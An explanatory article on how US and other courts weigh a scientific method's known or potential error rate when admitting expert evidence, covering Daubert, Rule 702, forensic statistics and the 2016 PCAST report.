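# Known error rates as a test for admitting scientific evidence in court

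## What does the law ask about error rates?

Federal judges in the United States weigh five considerations when they decide whether an expert witness may testify. One is the "known or potential rate of error" of the expert's scientific method, or how often it gives the wrong answer. The phrase comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, and most state courts now use the same list or a similar one. A firearms examiner who ties a bullet to a defendant's pistol may have to say how often the method is wrong, and so may an engineer who blames a defective tire for a crash. US law has never set an error rate above which evidence must be excluded, and judges sometimes admit methods for which nobody has an error rate.

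### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury hears it at all, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it, meaning how far to believe it. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both. An error rate can matter at either stage. A judge may exclude a method because it is wrong too often, or may admit it and leave the opposing lawyer to question the expert about the error rate on cross-examination.

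The stage at which a court considers error rates matters a great deal. In *Daubert*, and in the two later Supreme Court decisions that lawyers read with it, the plaintiffs needed experts to prove what had caused an injury. The trial judges found that expert evidence inadmissible or insufficient and gave judgment for the defendants without a trial. In criminal cases, the prosecution usually offers the forensic expert, and a jury that hears the word "match" may convict on it.

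Experts get this extra scrutiny because the rules let them offer opinions, even about events they never observed, while an ordinary witness reports what she saw or heard. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that this latitude assumes the expert's opinion has a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of a discipline. The judge's task, which lawyers call gatekeeping, is to check that assumption before the jury relies on it.

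### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American courts asked whether a new scientific technique was accepted in its own field, rather than how often it erred. The rule goes back to the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). A jury had convicted James Frye of second-degree murder after the trial judge refused to let a defense expert testify about the result of a "deception test", a forerunner of the polygraph that relied on blood pressure. The appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that a technique must have "gained general acceptance" in its field. The opinion is 669 words long, according to Jill Lepore's essay *On Evidence*, and its rule lasted seven decades.

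Under the Frye test, an error rate matters only indirectly. Scientists presumably care how often a technique fails, so their acceptance of it may reflect a low error rate, but the judge doesn't have to see the figures. The outcome also depends on who counts as part of the field. A technique will nearly always pass if the field consists of the people who practice it.

In *Daubert*, two children born with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, and their parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that both mothers had taken. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and found none showing that the drug caused malformations in human fetuses. The plaintiffs answered with eight experts, who relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and a reanalysis of the published human data. The lower courts ruled for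 the company, and the appeals court cited *Frye* because the field had not accepted the reanalysis.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, did not mention general acceptance, and the Court held that such a rigid requirement conflicted with their "liberal thrust". It instead made trial judges responsible for ensuring that an expert's testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation. The decision loosened the law by no longer requiring a new method to be generally accepted in its field, but it also tightened the law by requiring judges to examine the science.

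To help with that, the Court named some things to look at. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, counts five of them in a note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023):

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
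- whether standards control how practitioners use it, and whether someone maintains those standards;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The *Frye* question thus remains as one of five items. The opinion covers the third item, the error rate, in a single clause. For a particular scientific technique, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, "the court ordinarily should consider the known or potential rate of error". "Ordinarily" allows exceptions. "Potential" presumably covers a technique whose errors nobody has yet counted, though the justices did not explain how a judge would estimate such a rate. They also did not define an error or set a maximum rate.

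Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the Rules had displaced *Frye* but would have stopped there. He worried that the majority's general observations about science would oblige judges to become "amateur scientists". That worry is reasonable for error rates, because a judge can't interpret a study's percentage without knowing what the study counted.

### The voice-identification case

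The Court gave an example instead of a definition, citing the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Tamara Jo Smith* (1989). The facts of that case show that the error-rate factor decides little by itself.

Tamara and Tanya Smith were identical twins who telephoned banks, posed as bank employees and ordered transfers of money that did not exist. Because people often mistook one twin for the other, the prosecution used voice spectrography, in which a machine charts the frequency, time and energy of recorded speech and an examiner compares the charts of a known and an unknown voice. The government's expert, Hirotaka Nakasone, attributed most of the calls to Tanya and one "probably" to Tamara. The jury convicted Tamara on 31 of 37 counts, and she appealed.

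Nakasone cited several error rates, separating false identifications, which attribute a call to someone who did not make it, from false eliminations, which clear the person who did. In the largest study, Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University and the state police made 35,000 comparisons between 1968 and 1970, with 2.4 percent false identifications and about 6 percent false eliminations. A follow-up on real cases found no errors. A 1987 FBI report gave rates of 0.31 percent and 0.53 percent respectively, but only for comparisons in which the examiner had reached a decision. Nakasone added that he had done 150 analyses and had never been told of a misidentification. This is weaker evidence, because there may have been nobody in a position to know of one.

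On cross-examination he acknowledged two other studies, with reported error rates of 62.7 and 83.33 percent. He dismissed one because its examiners lacked training or had too few samples, and the other because it did not reproduce real conditions. He also conceded that no study had tested the voices of Black women, although both defendants were Black women.

The judges therefore had figures ranging from zero to more than 80 percent, and none for people like the accused. They upheld the decision to admit the testimony. They applied the Frye test, which the Seventh Circuit still used in 1989, and read it generously, accepting that a technique could be admitted even if it was fallible and some scientists opposed it. Smith had objected that courts counted only the scientists who used voice spectrography and left out linguists, psychologists and engineers who might reject it. The court was not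 persuaded, and thought the jury was sufficiently protected because it had heard the recordings, seen the charts and listened to a candid expert under "rigorous cross-examination".

The error-rate factor is older than either decision. The Seventh Circuit took its signs of reliability, including the potential rate of error, from *United States v. Williams*, a voice-identification case that the Second Circuit decided in 1978. *Daubert* turned the idea from these cases into a general standard, but did not adopt a rule for choosing between 0.31 percent and 83 percent.

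### Joiner and Kumho Tire

Two decisions later in the decade settled how strictly a judge must follow the list. Robert Joiner, an electrician for a Georgia city, developed lung cancer after working around transformer oils containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. LSU Law's *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed*, a teaching summary of the case, records that he smoked and had a family history of cancer, so he argued that PCBs had "promoted" the disease. His experts relied in part on experiments with mice, which had received much larger doses than he had and by a different route. The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

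Under *Joiner*, a higher court may overturn a ruling on expert evidence only for "abuse of discretion", meaning that the trial judge ruled unreasonably. It may not overturn a ruling just because the appeal judges would have decided differently. Two trial judges can therefore read the same error-rate studies, reach opposite conclusions, and have both rulings upheld on appeal.

The other addition concerns the step from data to opinion. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to examine an expert's method and leave the conclusions alone. In *Joiner*, it said that the two are not entirely distinct, and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Justice Stevens objected in a separate opinion that when qualified experts use an acceptable method, the jury should judge the strength of their conclusion. Under the majority's view, if a study measured how often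 trained examiners err on clean samples, an expert who applies that figure to a damaged sample must justify that step, much as Joiner's experts had to justify applying results from mice to a man.

*Kumho Tire* dealt with experts who do not claim to be scientists. A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out in July 1993, killing one passenger and severely injuring others. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He said that underinflating or overloading a tire leaves four kinds of physical trace, and if he found fewer than two of them, he concluded that a defect had caused the failure. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed all four traces to some degree, but Carlson judged the traces insignificant. Yet he could not tell from the same inspection whether the tire had traveled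 more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Carlson's testimony. It held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony, and that they may use the *Daubert* factors for an engineer too. Breyer wrote, for example, that a judge might ask how often an engineer's experience-based method "has produced erroneous results". Nobody in the case had such an error rate. The Court upheld the exclusion because no article supported Carlson's two-sign test, no other expert seemed to use it, and his only support for it was his own word.

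The Court was equally firm that the factors are not a checklist. They "may or may not be pertinent", depending on the issue and the kind of expertise, and the Court declined to say that any factor always or never applies to a given class of evidence. It also added the word "high" to the error-rate factor, so that a judge may ask whether there is a high known or potential rate of error, but it did not say how high. In a short concurrence, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the factors are "not holy writ", but that a judge who fails to apply one of them in a particular case may be acting unreasonably.

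A missing error rate therefore does not automatically bar evidence. The advisory committee drew the same conclusion when it revised the rule in 2000 to incorporate these decisions. It wrote that no single factor is necessarily dispositive and noted that judges had rejected experts only in exceptional cases since *Daubert*. This flexibility is sensible because some honest expertise has never been studied, and a fixed maximum error rate would make little sense across fields where wrong answers have such different consequences. But it also means that courts may admit both well-measured and unmeasured methods, and neither party can be sure of the outcome beforehand. Parties therefore have less incentive to study a method's error rate.

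### Rule 702 since December 2023

The text that judges apply today is Rule 702, which took its current form on December 1, 2023. A qualified expert may testify if the side offering the testimony (the proponent) shows the court that it is "more likely than not" that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
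- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 does not contain the words "error rate". Error rates are relevant under (c), as one way of showing that a method is reliable, and under (d), as a limit on what an expert can claim for the result.

"More likely than not" is the preponderance standard, the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases, and it already governed these questions before 2023. The committee wrote it into the text because many courts were not applying it. When a party objected that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, these courts treated the objection as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved and left it to the jury. In its 2023 note in the U.S. Code, the committee calls such rulings an incorrect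 application of the rules. The judge must first decide whether the basis for the testimony is sufficient. Once the judge finds that it is, any remaining criticisms are questions of weight for the jury, such as the committee's example of an expert who has not read every study in existence.

This standard of proof, "more likely than not," describes how sure the judge must be that a method is reliable, which is different from the method's error rate, or how often it goes wrong. A judge might be quite certain, from good studies, that a test errs one time in ten, and would still have to decide whether that is reliable enough. The rule doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Proponents also don't have to show that their expert is right. The committee quotes an appeals court's remark that reliability is a lower requirement than correctness, which is why testimony from experts on opposite sides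 of a case can be admissible.

The proponent of scientific evidence carries the burden of persuading the judge to admit it, so if nobody has measured a method's error rate, that should count against the proponent. The proponent may still persuade the judge by other means, since the error rate is only one factor.

The older wording of (d) required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. The marked-up text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* shows that the committee struck those words and made the expert's opinion the subject of the sentence. The new wording is aimed at examiners who follow every step of a sound procedure and then claim more than it supports, for instance by saying that a bullet can have come from no other gun in the world. The committee reasoned that jurors may lack the knowledge to notice when an expert has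 gone too far.

The committee had forensic evidence particularly in mind. In its note, it advises that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute or 100 percent certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and so open to error. It adds that the judge "should (where possible) receive an estimate" of the method's known or potential error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. It also says that an expert who compares features, such as the marks on two bullets, must draw only inferences that the method can support.

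That is the most direct official statement on error rates since *Daubert*, though it is hedged twice in one sentence. It also appears in a note, which guides judges but does not bind them as the rule does. Daniel Capra (2024), the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, explains how it ended up there. A 2016 report on forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had convinced him that something had to change. Someone asked him whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and then write a long note with reliability requirements for forensic evidence. He said it could not, because a note may explain a change in the text but may not set wide-ranging standards of its own.

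The committee also decided against a separate rule for forensic experts. According to its account in Open Casebook, a subcommittee found that such a rule would overlap awkwardly with Rule 702, and that detailed requirements would need extensive input from scientists, who disagreed about what the requirements should be. The committee settled for the general amendment and the paragraph of advice. It said the amendment imposed no new procedures and told judges not to "nitpick" an expert's wording. It has since proposed a Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to some machine-generated evidence. The amendment left trial judges' discretion under *Joiner* unchanged, so whether it changes outcomes depends on them.

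### States, Canada and England

Rule 702 binds only federal courts. Each state chooses its own test, and several large states, including New York, California, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use a version of the Frye test. In those states, a lawyer who wants to attack a method's error rate has to present it as a reason scientists do not generally accept the method.

States have been moving toward *Daubert*. Maryland's highest court adopted its five factors in 2020, in *Rochkind v. Stevenson*, a case about childhood exposure to lead paint. The court also adopted five more that the federal advisory committee had collected in its 2000 note, such as whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. New Jersey began using the *Daubert* factors in civil cases in 2018 and in criminal cases in 2023, with *State v. Olenowski*, which concerned police officers trained to recognize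 drug impairment. In a second opinion that year, the New Jersey court departed from *Joiner* by having appeal judges review the reliability of expert evidence in criminal cases afresh, so that one ruling on a method can settle the matter for the whole state.

Courts in other common-law countries ask similar questions under less elaborate rules. In *R v J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada drew on the *Daubert* factors, including error rate, to assess novel science. It upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a defense psychiatrist's evidence that the accused did not fit the profile of a sexual offender. England and Wales have no equivalent statute; the Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test in 2011, but the government declined to legislate. Since 2014, the Criminal Practice Directions have listed matters for criminal courts to consider when judging whether expert opinion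 is reliable enough to admit, including whether an expert who relies on a test or measurement has taken proper account of its precision or margin of uncertainty. As in the United States, the directions set no maximum margin.

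## What is an error rate, and how is it measured?

An error rate is the number of wrong answers a method gives, divided by the number of chances it had to give one. A forensic examiner who compares two fingerprints, bullets or DNA samples can make two kinds of error, each with its own rate. The false positive rate is the share of pairs from different sources that examiners call a match, and the false negative rate is the share of pairs from the same source that they call different. In a criminal trial, a false positive can help convict an innocent person, while a false negative usually helps a guilty person.

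Lawyers often use "error" for a mistake that someone could have avoided. Scientists also count the wrong answers that a sound procedure gives by chance, as PCAST explained in its 2016 report. If two people's fingerprints happen to look alike and an examiner calls them a match, the result is a false positive even if the examiner was careful.

### The chance that a reported match is right

Suppose researchers give examiners pairs of samples and know the true answer for each pair. They can then calculate:

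- false positive rate = different pairs called a match ÷ all truly different pairs
- false negative rate = matching pairs called different ÷ all truly matching pairs
- sensitivity = matching pairs called a match ÷ all truly matching pairs (1 minus the false negative rate)
- chance that a reported match is right = matching pairs called a match ÷ all pairs called a match

A juror who hears that two samples match needs to know how likely a reported match is to be correct. Medical statisticians call this probability the positive predictive value, and computer scientists call it precision. It depends on the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the base rate, which is the proportion of compared pairs that truly match.

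The table shows the expected results of 1,000 comparisons at two base rates, assuming examiners have a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 5 percent.

| | 100 pairs truly match | 10 pairs truly match |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs called a match | 95 | 9.5 |
| Matching pairs called different | 5 | 0.5 |
| Different pairs called a match | 9 | 9.9 |
| Different pairs called different | 891 | 980.1 |
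| Reported matches that are right | 95 of 104 (91%) | 9.5 of 19.4 (49%) |

The examiners are equally good in both columns. In the second column, true matches are so rare that a 1 percent error rate among 990 different pairs produces about as many false matches as true ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Teaching notes from the University of Washington's *Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics* describe the positive predictive value as a difficult quantity because it varies with how common the disease is, whereas laboratories can measure the two error rates directly.

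In *United States v. Chester* (2016), a federal court in Illinois confused the false positive rate for firearms examination, which it put at about 2 percent, with the likelihood that an expert's testimony of a match is incorrect. David Kaye (2016), in *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study*, used invented numbers to show the difference. He assumed that examiners wrongly report a match for 2 percent of non-matching pairs and miss 70 percent of matching pairs. With 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs, 10 of the 160 reported matches are wrong, or about 6 percent. With 100 matching and 1,000 non-matching pairs, 20 of the 50 reported matches are wrong, or 40 percent.

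Both error rates also determine how strong a piece of evidence is. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often examiners report a match for matching pairs than for different ones. In the table it is 95 percent divided by 1 percent, or 95. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, says to multiply the odds before the test by this ratio:

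odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If 100 of 1,000 pairs are true matches, the odds that a pair is a true match rise from 1 to 9 before the examiner reports a match to 95 to 9 afterward, a probability of 91 percent. If only 10 are true matches, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 95 to 99, a probability of just under 50 percent. A low false positive rate does not by itself make a reported match informative. Kaye pointed out that an examiner with a false positive rate of 2 percent who also misses 98 percent of true matches will report a match equally often for both kinds of pair. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a reported match does not change the odds.

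### The ceiling on a DNA match

The false positive rate matters most for the methods that look strongest. DNA analysts usually report a random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same DNA profile by coincidence, and it may be as low as one in a billion. But a laboratory may also report a false match because someone switched two samples, contaminated one or misread a result. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, combined the two risks in one formula, which assumes that the laboratory always detects a true match:

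likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

RMP is the random match probability, and FPP is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between samples whose profiles differ. The sum in brackets covers both ways a reported match can implicate the wrong person. If the laboratory never reported a false match, a one-in-a-billion profile would give a likelihood ratio of a billion. If it falsely reports a match for one in a thousand pairs of differing samples, the sum is about 0.001 and the ratio drops to about 1,000. Even if analysts examined enough DNA to make a coincidental match a one-in-a-trillion event, the ratio would still be about 1,000.

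A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is plenty when other evidence already points to the suspect, but it may be far too low when police found him by searching a DNA database. If the other evidence puts the odds that he left the sample at 1 to 1,000, the match only makes them even. With a laboratory error rate of one in 10,000, the odds would be 10 to 1 that he left it, and with a rate of one in 100, they would be 10 to 1 that he did not. Thompson and colleagues call it the "false positive fallacy" to assume that a 1 percent false positive rate makes every reported match 99 percent certain.

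The rates in these examples are illustrative. Commentators at the time put the real false positive rate between one in 100 and one in 1,000, but nobody had measured it well. Yet no court had rejected DNA evidence for lacking a false positive rate, though courts in many places refused it without a valid random match probability. Some judges reasoned that jurors can use common sense to judge the risk of a mislabeled tube. Thompson and colleagues answered that a juror may understand how a mix-up happens without knowing whether it happens once in 100 tests or once in 10,000.

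Others relied on retesting, which helps but might not have caught the error in Timothy Durham's case. A Tulsa jury convicted him in 1993 of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's type. A second analyst might have misread it the same way. More discriminating tests later excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

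### Why casework cannot supply the rate

An error rate is hard to estimate from a laboratory's record in real cases because casework has no ground truth, meaning a right answer known independently of the method. An examiner compares a print from a burglary with a suspect's finger because nobody knows who left it. A conviction doesn't show that the examiner was right, since the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's testimony.

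A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. He based this on the one mistake he knew of among the roughly 11 million identifications the bureau had made in 11 years. PCAST called this an obvious fallacy because it assumed that every error had come to light. The FBI's own controlled studies suggested a rate of roughly one in several hundred. Long experience has the same weakness, because examiners who rarely find out about their mistakes can't count them or learn from them.

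In digital forensics, where investigators search seized computers for evidence, a tool's wide use is evidence of a low error rate only if users notice its errors. Some people assume they do, and argue that users would abandon a tool with a high error rate. *Measuring Accuracy of Automated Parsing and Categorization Tools and Processes* (James, Lopez-Fernandez and Gladyshev, 2015) compares tools with a thorough, peer-reviewed examination by an expert, which it calls a gold standard. It acknowledges that the expert may also miss things. The method therefore measures how often a tool agrees with a good examiner. That may be useful to a laboratory, but it is not an error rate in the strict sense, because a file that both the tool and the expert overlook is not counted as an error.

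### How a black-box study works

Researchers measure error rates by testing examiners on samples whose source is known. They fire bullets from labeled guns, or collect prints from people whose identity they have recorded, and assemble pairs that they know match or differ. They then give many of these pairs to many examiners and count the mistakes. This is called a black-box study because it tests the examiners' answers without examining their reasoning. PCAST considers it the only way to validate a method that depends on human judgment. In one fingerprint study that PCAST praised, FBI researchers tested 169 examiners on 744 pairs.

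A reliable error rate requires a well-designed study. PCAST wants samples as difficult as those in real cases, drawn from the relevant populations, because an error rate for clean, complete fingerprints does not apply to smudged fragments. Neither the examiners nor anyone they interact with during the study should know the correct answers. The researchers should choose their method of analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and publish their data. Separate groups should reach similar results. Researchers also have to decide how to count "inconclusive" answers, and their choice can change the error rate considerably.

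Even a careful study may make a method look better than it is. Examiners usually volunteer, and the better ones may be more willing to do so. They also know they are being tested, which tends to change how people behave.

Proficiency tests, which laboratories give their staff to keep their accreditation, are a poorer source of error rates. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) quotes a leading test manufacturer's warning that its results "should not be used to determine forensic science discipline error rates". The tests are often easy, and the president of the main American supplier has said publicly that the forensic community prefers easy tests. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how an examiner would do with a difficult sample.

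Blind tests, which managers slip into routine work, would be better. A study for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found them feasible for DNA laboratories but "fraught with problems". According to Thompson and colleagues, it estimated that blind-testing 150 laboratories twice a year would cost between $450,000 and $3 million annually. That seems cheap given what depends on the results, but the study's directors recommended deferring the program while the institute assessed cheaper alternatives such as outside audits.

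### Whose error rate?

An error rate may describe a method, a laboratory, an examiner or a single case, and these rates can differ widely. A black-box study gives the average error rate of the examiners who took part. In one firearms study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so the average was higher than the error rate of most examiners and much lower than that of a few.

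A laboratory's error rate also includes mislabeled samples and other slips that a study may leave out, and it reflects any checks that catch mistakes before a report goes out. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objects that PCAST used studies that measured individual analysts rather than the method, and that did not allow the second examination accredited laboratories normally require. The first objection is weak because, when a method consists largely of an examiner's judgment, researchers cannot count the method's errors separately from the examiner's.

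If two examiners each make a false identification in 1 percent of comparisons, and their errors are independent, both will make one in only 1 of every 10,000 comparisons. But their errors may well not be independent, because similar prints from different people may fool both examiners, and a reviewer who knows the first examiner's answer may lean toward it. A laboratory that wants its error rate to reflect a second examiner's review could include that review in the study that measures the rate.

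The risk of error in a single case may be higher or lower than any of these averages. Examiners are less likely to misjudge a clear fingerprint than a smudged one. When police find a suspect through a DNA database, the laboratory may have tested his sample years earlier in another building. That would make an accidental switch with the crime-scene sample much less likely, though a misreading is still possible. Nobody can measure an error rate for one case, because the case happens only once. An expert can only start from a measured rate and explain how this case resembles or differs from those in the study.

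A judge deciding whether to admit the evidence mainly needs the method's error rate, because Rule 702(c) concerns whether the method is reliable. That rate should be measured on samples like the one in dispute. The examiner's own test results matter under Rule 702(d), which concerns how the expert applied the method, and the laboratory's record helps the judge or jury decide how far to trust this result. PCAST says experts should disclose the method's false positive rate and sensitivity along with their own proficiency results. None of these figures alone gives the chance that this particular match is wrong, because that also depends on the rest of the evidence.

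### How high could the true rate be?

A method that sometimes errs may produce no errors in a small study. Statisticians therefore report an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the number of errors they counted.

For a study with no errors the calculation is short. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The conventional 95 percent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

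upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Only pairs that truly differ count as trials when bounding the false positive rate. An examiner who took two proficiency tests a year, each with one such pair, would need almost thirty years without an error to show a false positive rate below 5 percent. A single mistake raises the bound noticeably. If an examiner makes one error in 100 trials, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the upper bound is about 4.7 percent.

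PCAST says that an expert whose method made no errors in 100 tests should tell the jury that the error rate could be as high as 3 percent. Statisticians have several accepted formulas for this upper bound, which give between 1.9 and 3.2 percent here, and PCAST would accept any of them. It also wrote that there is less than a 5 percent probability that the true rate is higher, a common but loose description. Strictly, if the true rate were 3 percent or more, a study of this size would have at most about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors.

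The formula assumes independent trials. Three hundred comparisons by three examiners are weaker evidence than one comparison by each of 300 examiners, because each examiner may repeat the same habits. The bound also accounts only for random sampling error. If the samples were too easy, a larger study will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the bias.

### Significance levels and p-values

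In civil cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, experts often present a percentage that looks like an error rate. They typically compare how often exposed and unexposed people fall ill, then report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the exposure had no effect and any difference were due to chance alone. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, a cutoff known as the significance level.

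The significance level resembles a false positive rate. If a drug is harmless and the study has no other flaw, a researcher using the conventional 5 percent level will wrongly report an effect in about one study in twenty. Kaye (2017), in *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule*, suspects that this convention led PCAST to write in its appendix that a reliable method's false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent". PCAST gave no reason for the number. Kaye traces the convention to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1926 described the 5 percent line as his personal preference.

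Kaye thinks a fixed cutoff is a mistake for forensic methods too. A test with a false positive rate of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 70 percent has a likelihood ratio of 7, which is enough to raise a probability of 33 percent to 78 percent. A doctor would not ignore such a test, and Kaye argues that a jury that understands its limits could use it too. PCAST itself wrote in a 2017 addendum that the acceptable error rate depends on context.

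A significance level is not a method's error rate. A researcher chooses the level before looking at the data, while an error rate comes from counting mistakes against known answers. A 5 percent significance level also accounts only for chance. If people who took a drug were also more likely to smoke, or misremembered their doses, such studies could be wrong far more than 5 percent of the time. To measure the error rate of this kind of research, researchers would have to test its methods on many exposures whose true effects were already known. The significance level also does not limit false negatives, and a small study may miss a real hazard most of the time.

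A p-value is also not the chance that a particular finding is wrong. Judge Jed Rakoff, who later advised PCAST, made that mistake in *In re Ephedra Products Liability Litigation* (2005), a case about injuries from an herbal stimulant. He wrote that a p-value of .05 means "one chance in twenty" that sampling error caused the result. *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary*, a post by a defense lawyer, criticizes him for this and for arguing that a 5 percent threshold raises a plaintiff's burden above "more likely than not". The argument about the burden depends on the misreading of the p-value, because requiring significance at the 5 percent level would far exceed the civil standard if it meant requiring 95 percent certainty.

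When scientists test at the 5 percent significance level, more than 5 percent of their significant results can be wrong, for the same reason that a 1 percent false positive rate does not make a match 99 percent certain. Suppose scientists study 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful, and their studies detect 80 percent of the harmful ones. At the 5 percent level they will get 80 correct findings of harm and 45 false ones from the 900 harmless chemicals, so 36 percent of their significant results will be wrong.

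Courts have had similar trouble with confidence intervals, the ranges that researchers report around an estimate. Kaye and Stern (2025) wrote the chapter *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* for the current edition of the manual that federal judges use for scientific evidence. *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* reports that they name several often-cited decisions that define the term wrongly, and that they correct language from another chapter in the manual's previous edition. The "95 percent" in a confidence interval is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repeated studies, not the probability that the true value lies in the particular interval before the court.

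## What did the 2016 White House report on forensic science find?

In 2015, President Barack Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) whether scientists could do more to ensure that the forensic evidence used in US courts was valid. The council, made up of scientists and engineers mostly from universities and industry, replied in September 2016 with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, which reviewed seven ways of comparing a sample from a crime with a sample from a suspect. The council found clear evidence for two methods, fingerprint comparison and the analysis of DNA from one or two people. It found one sound study of firearms examiners. DNA analysts had tested complex mixtures only within narrow limits, and nobody had shown that examiners could reliably match bitemarks, shoeprints or hair.

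The geneticist Eric Lander chaired the working group. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted nine current or former federal judges. In Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016), John Butler of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, described the central question as "Do you have data to support your claims?"

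### The errors that prompted it

DNA analysis exposed the weakness of older forensic methods, but it first had to be made reliable. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York judge refused to admit DNA evidence against a janitor accused of murder after experts for both sides agreed that it was unreliable. Scientists then developed dependable procedures, and lawyers began using DNA to recheck old convictions. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 convicted people, including 20 sentenced to death. According to PCAST, roughly half of these convictions had relied partly on untested methods or invalid claims of accuracy. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst linked him to a hair from a stocking mask. DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was his and that one came from a dog.

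In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing testimony about hair comparison in more than 3,000 criminal cases. The first results, published in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the cases where prosecutors used hair evidence against a defendant at trial. Of the 28 examiners who had testified, 26 had done this. Some said or implied that a hair could have come from nobody else. Others attached an unsupported probability to the match, or cited their record of successful cases. The reviewers looked for exaggerated testimony and did not check whose hair it was. The 95 percent is therefore not an error rate for hair comparison, since an examiner can overstate a correct match.

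After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Portland, Oregon. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, although the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. The examiner had marked seven features in the print and then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, agreed. An international committee set up by the FBI blamed the error on confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects.

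The broadest criticism came from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, in a 2009 report that Congress had requested. Its committee blamed the whole system rather than a few bad analysts or laboratories. It concluded that much forensic evidence reached trial "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". PCAST saw a remaining need to define clearly what would count as validation and to check individual methods against that standard.

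### PCAST's standard

PCAST divided validity into two parts to match Rule 702. A method has foundational validity, which corresponds to 702(c), if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner tends to reach the same answer twice, and reproducible if different examiners tend to agree. Validity as applied, which corresponds to 702(d), concerns the particular case. The examiner must have shown in realistic tests that she can use the method, must make her notes available for others to check, and must show that the samples in the validation studies are relevant to the one in dispute.

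The evidence needed to validate a method depends on how much the method relies on judgment. Researchers can test each step separately if a laboratory follows precise, measurable steps. When examiners decide for themselves which features matter and how much similarity is enough, researchers have to test the examiners. PCAST wanted more than one black-box study of such methods, so that a single lucky or flawed study could not validate a whole field.

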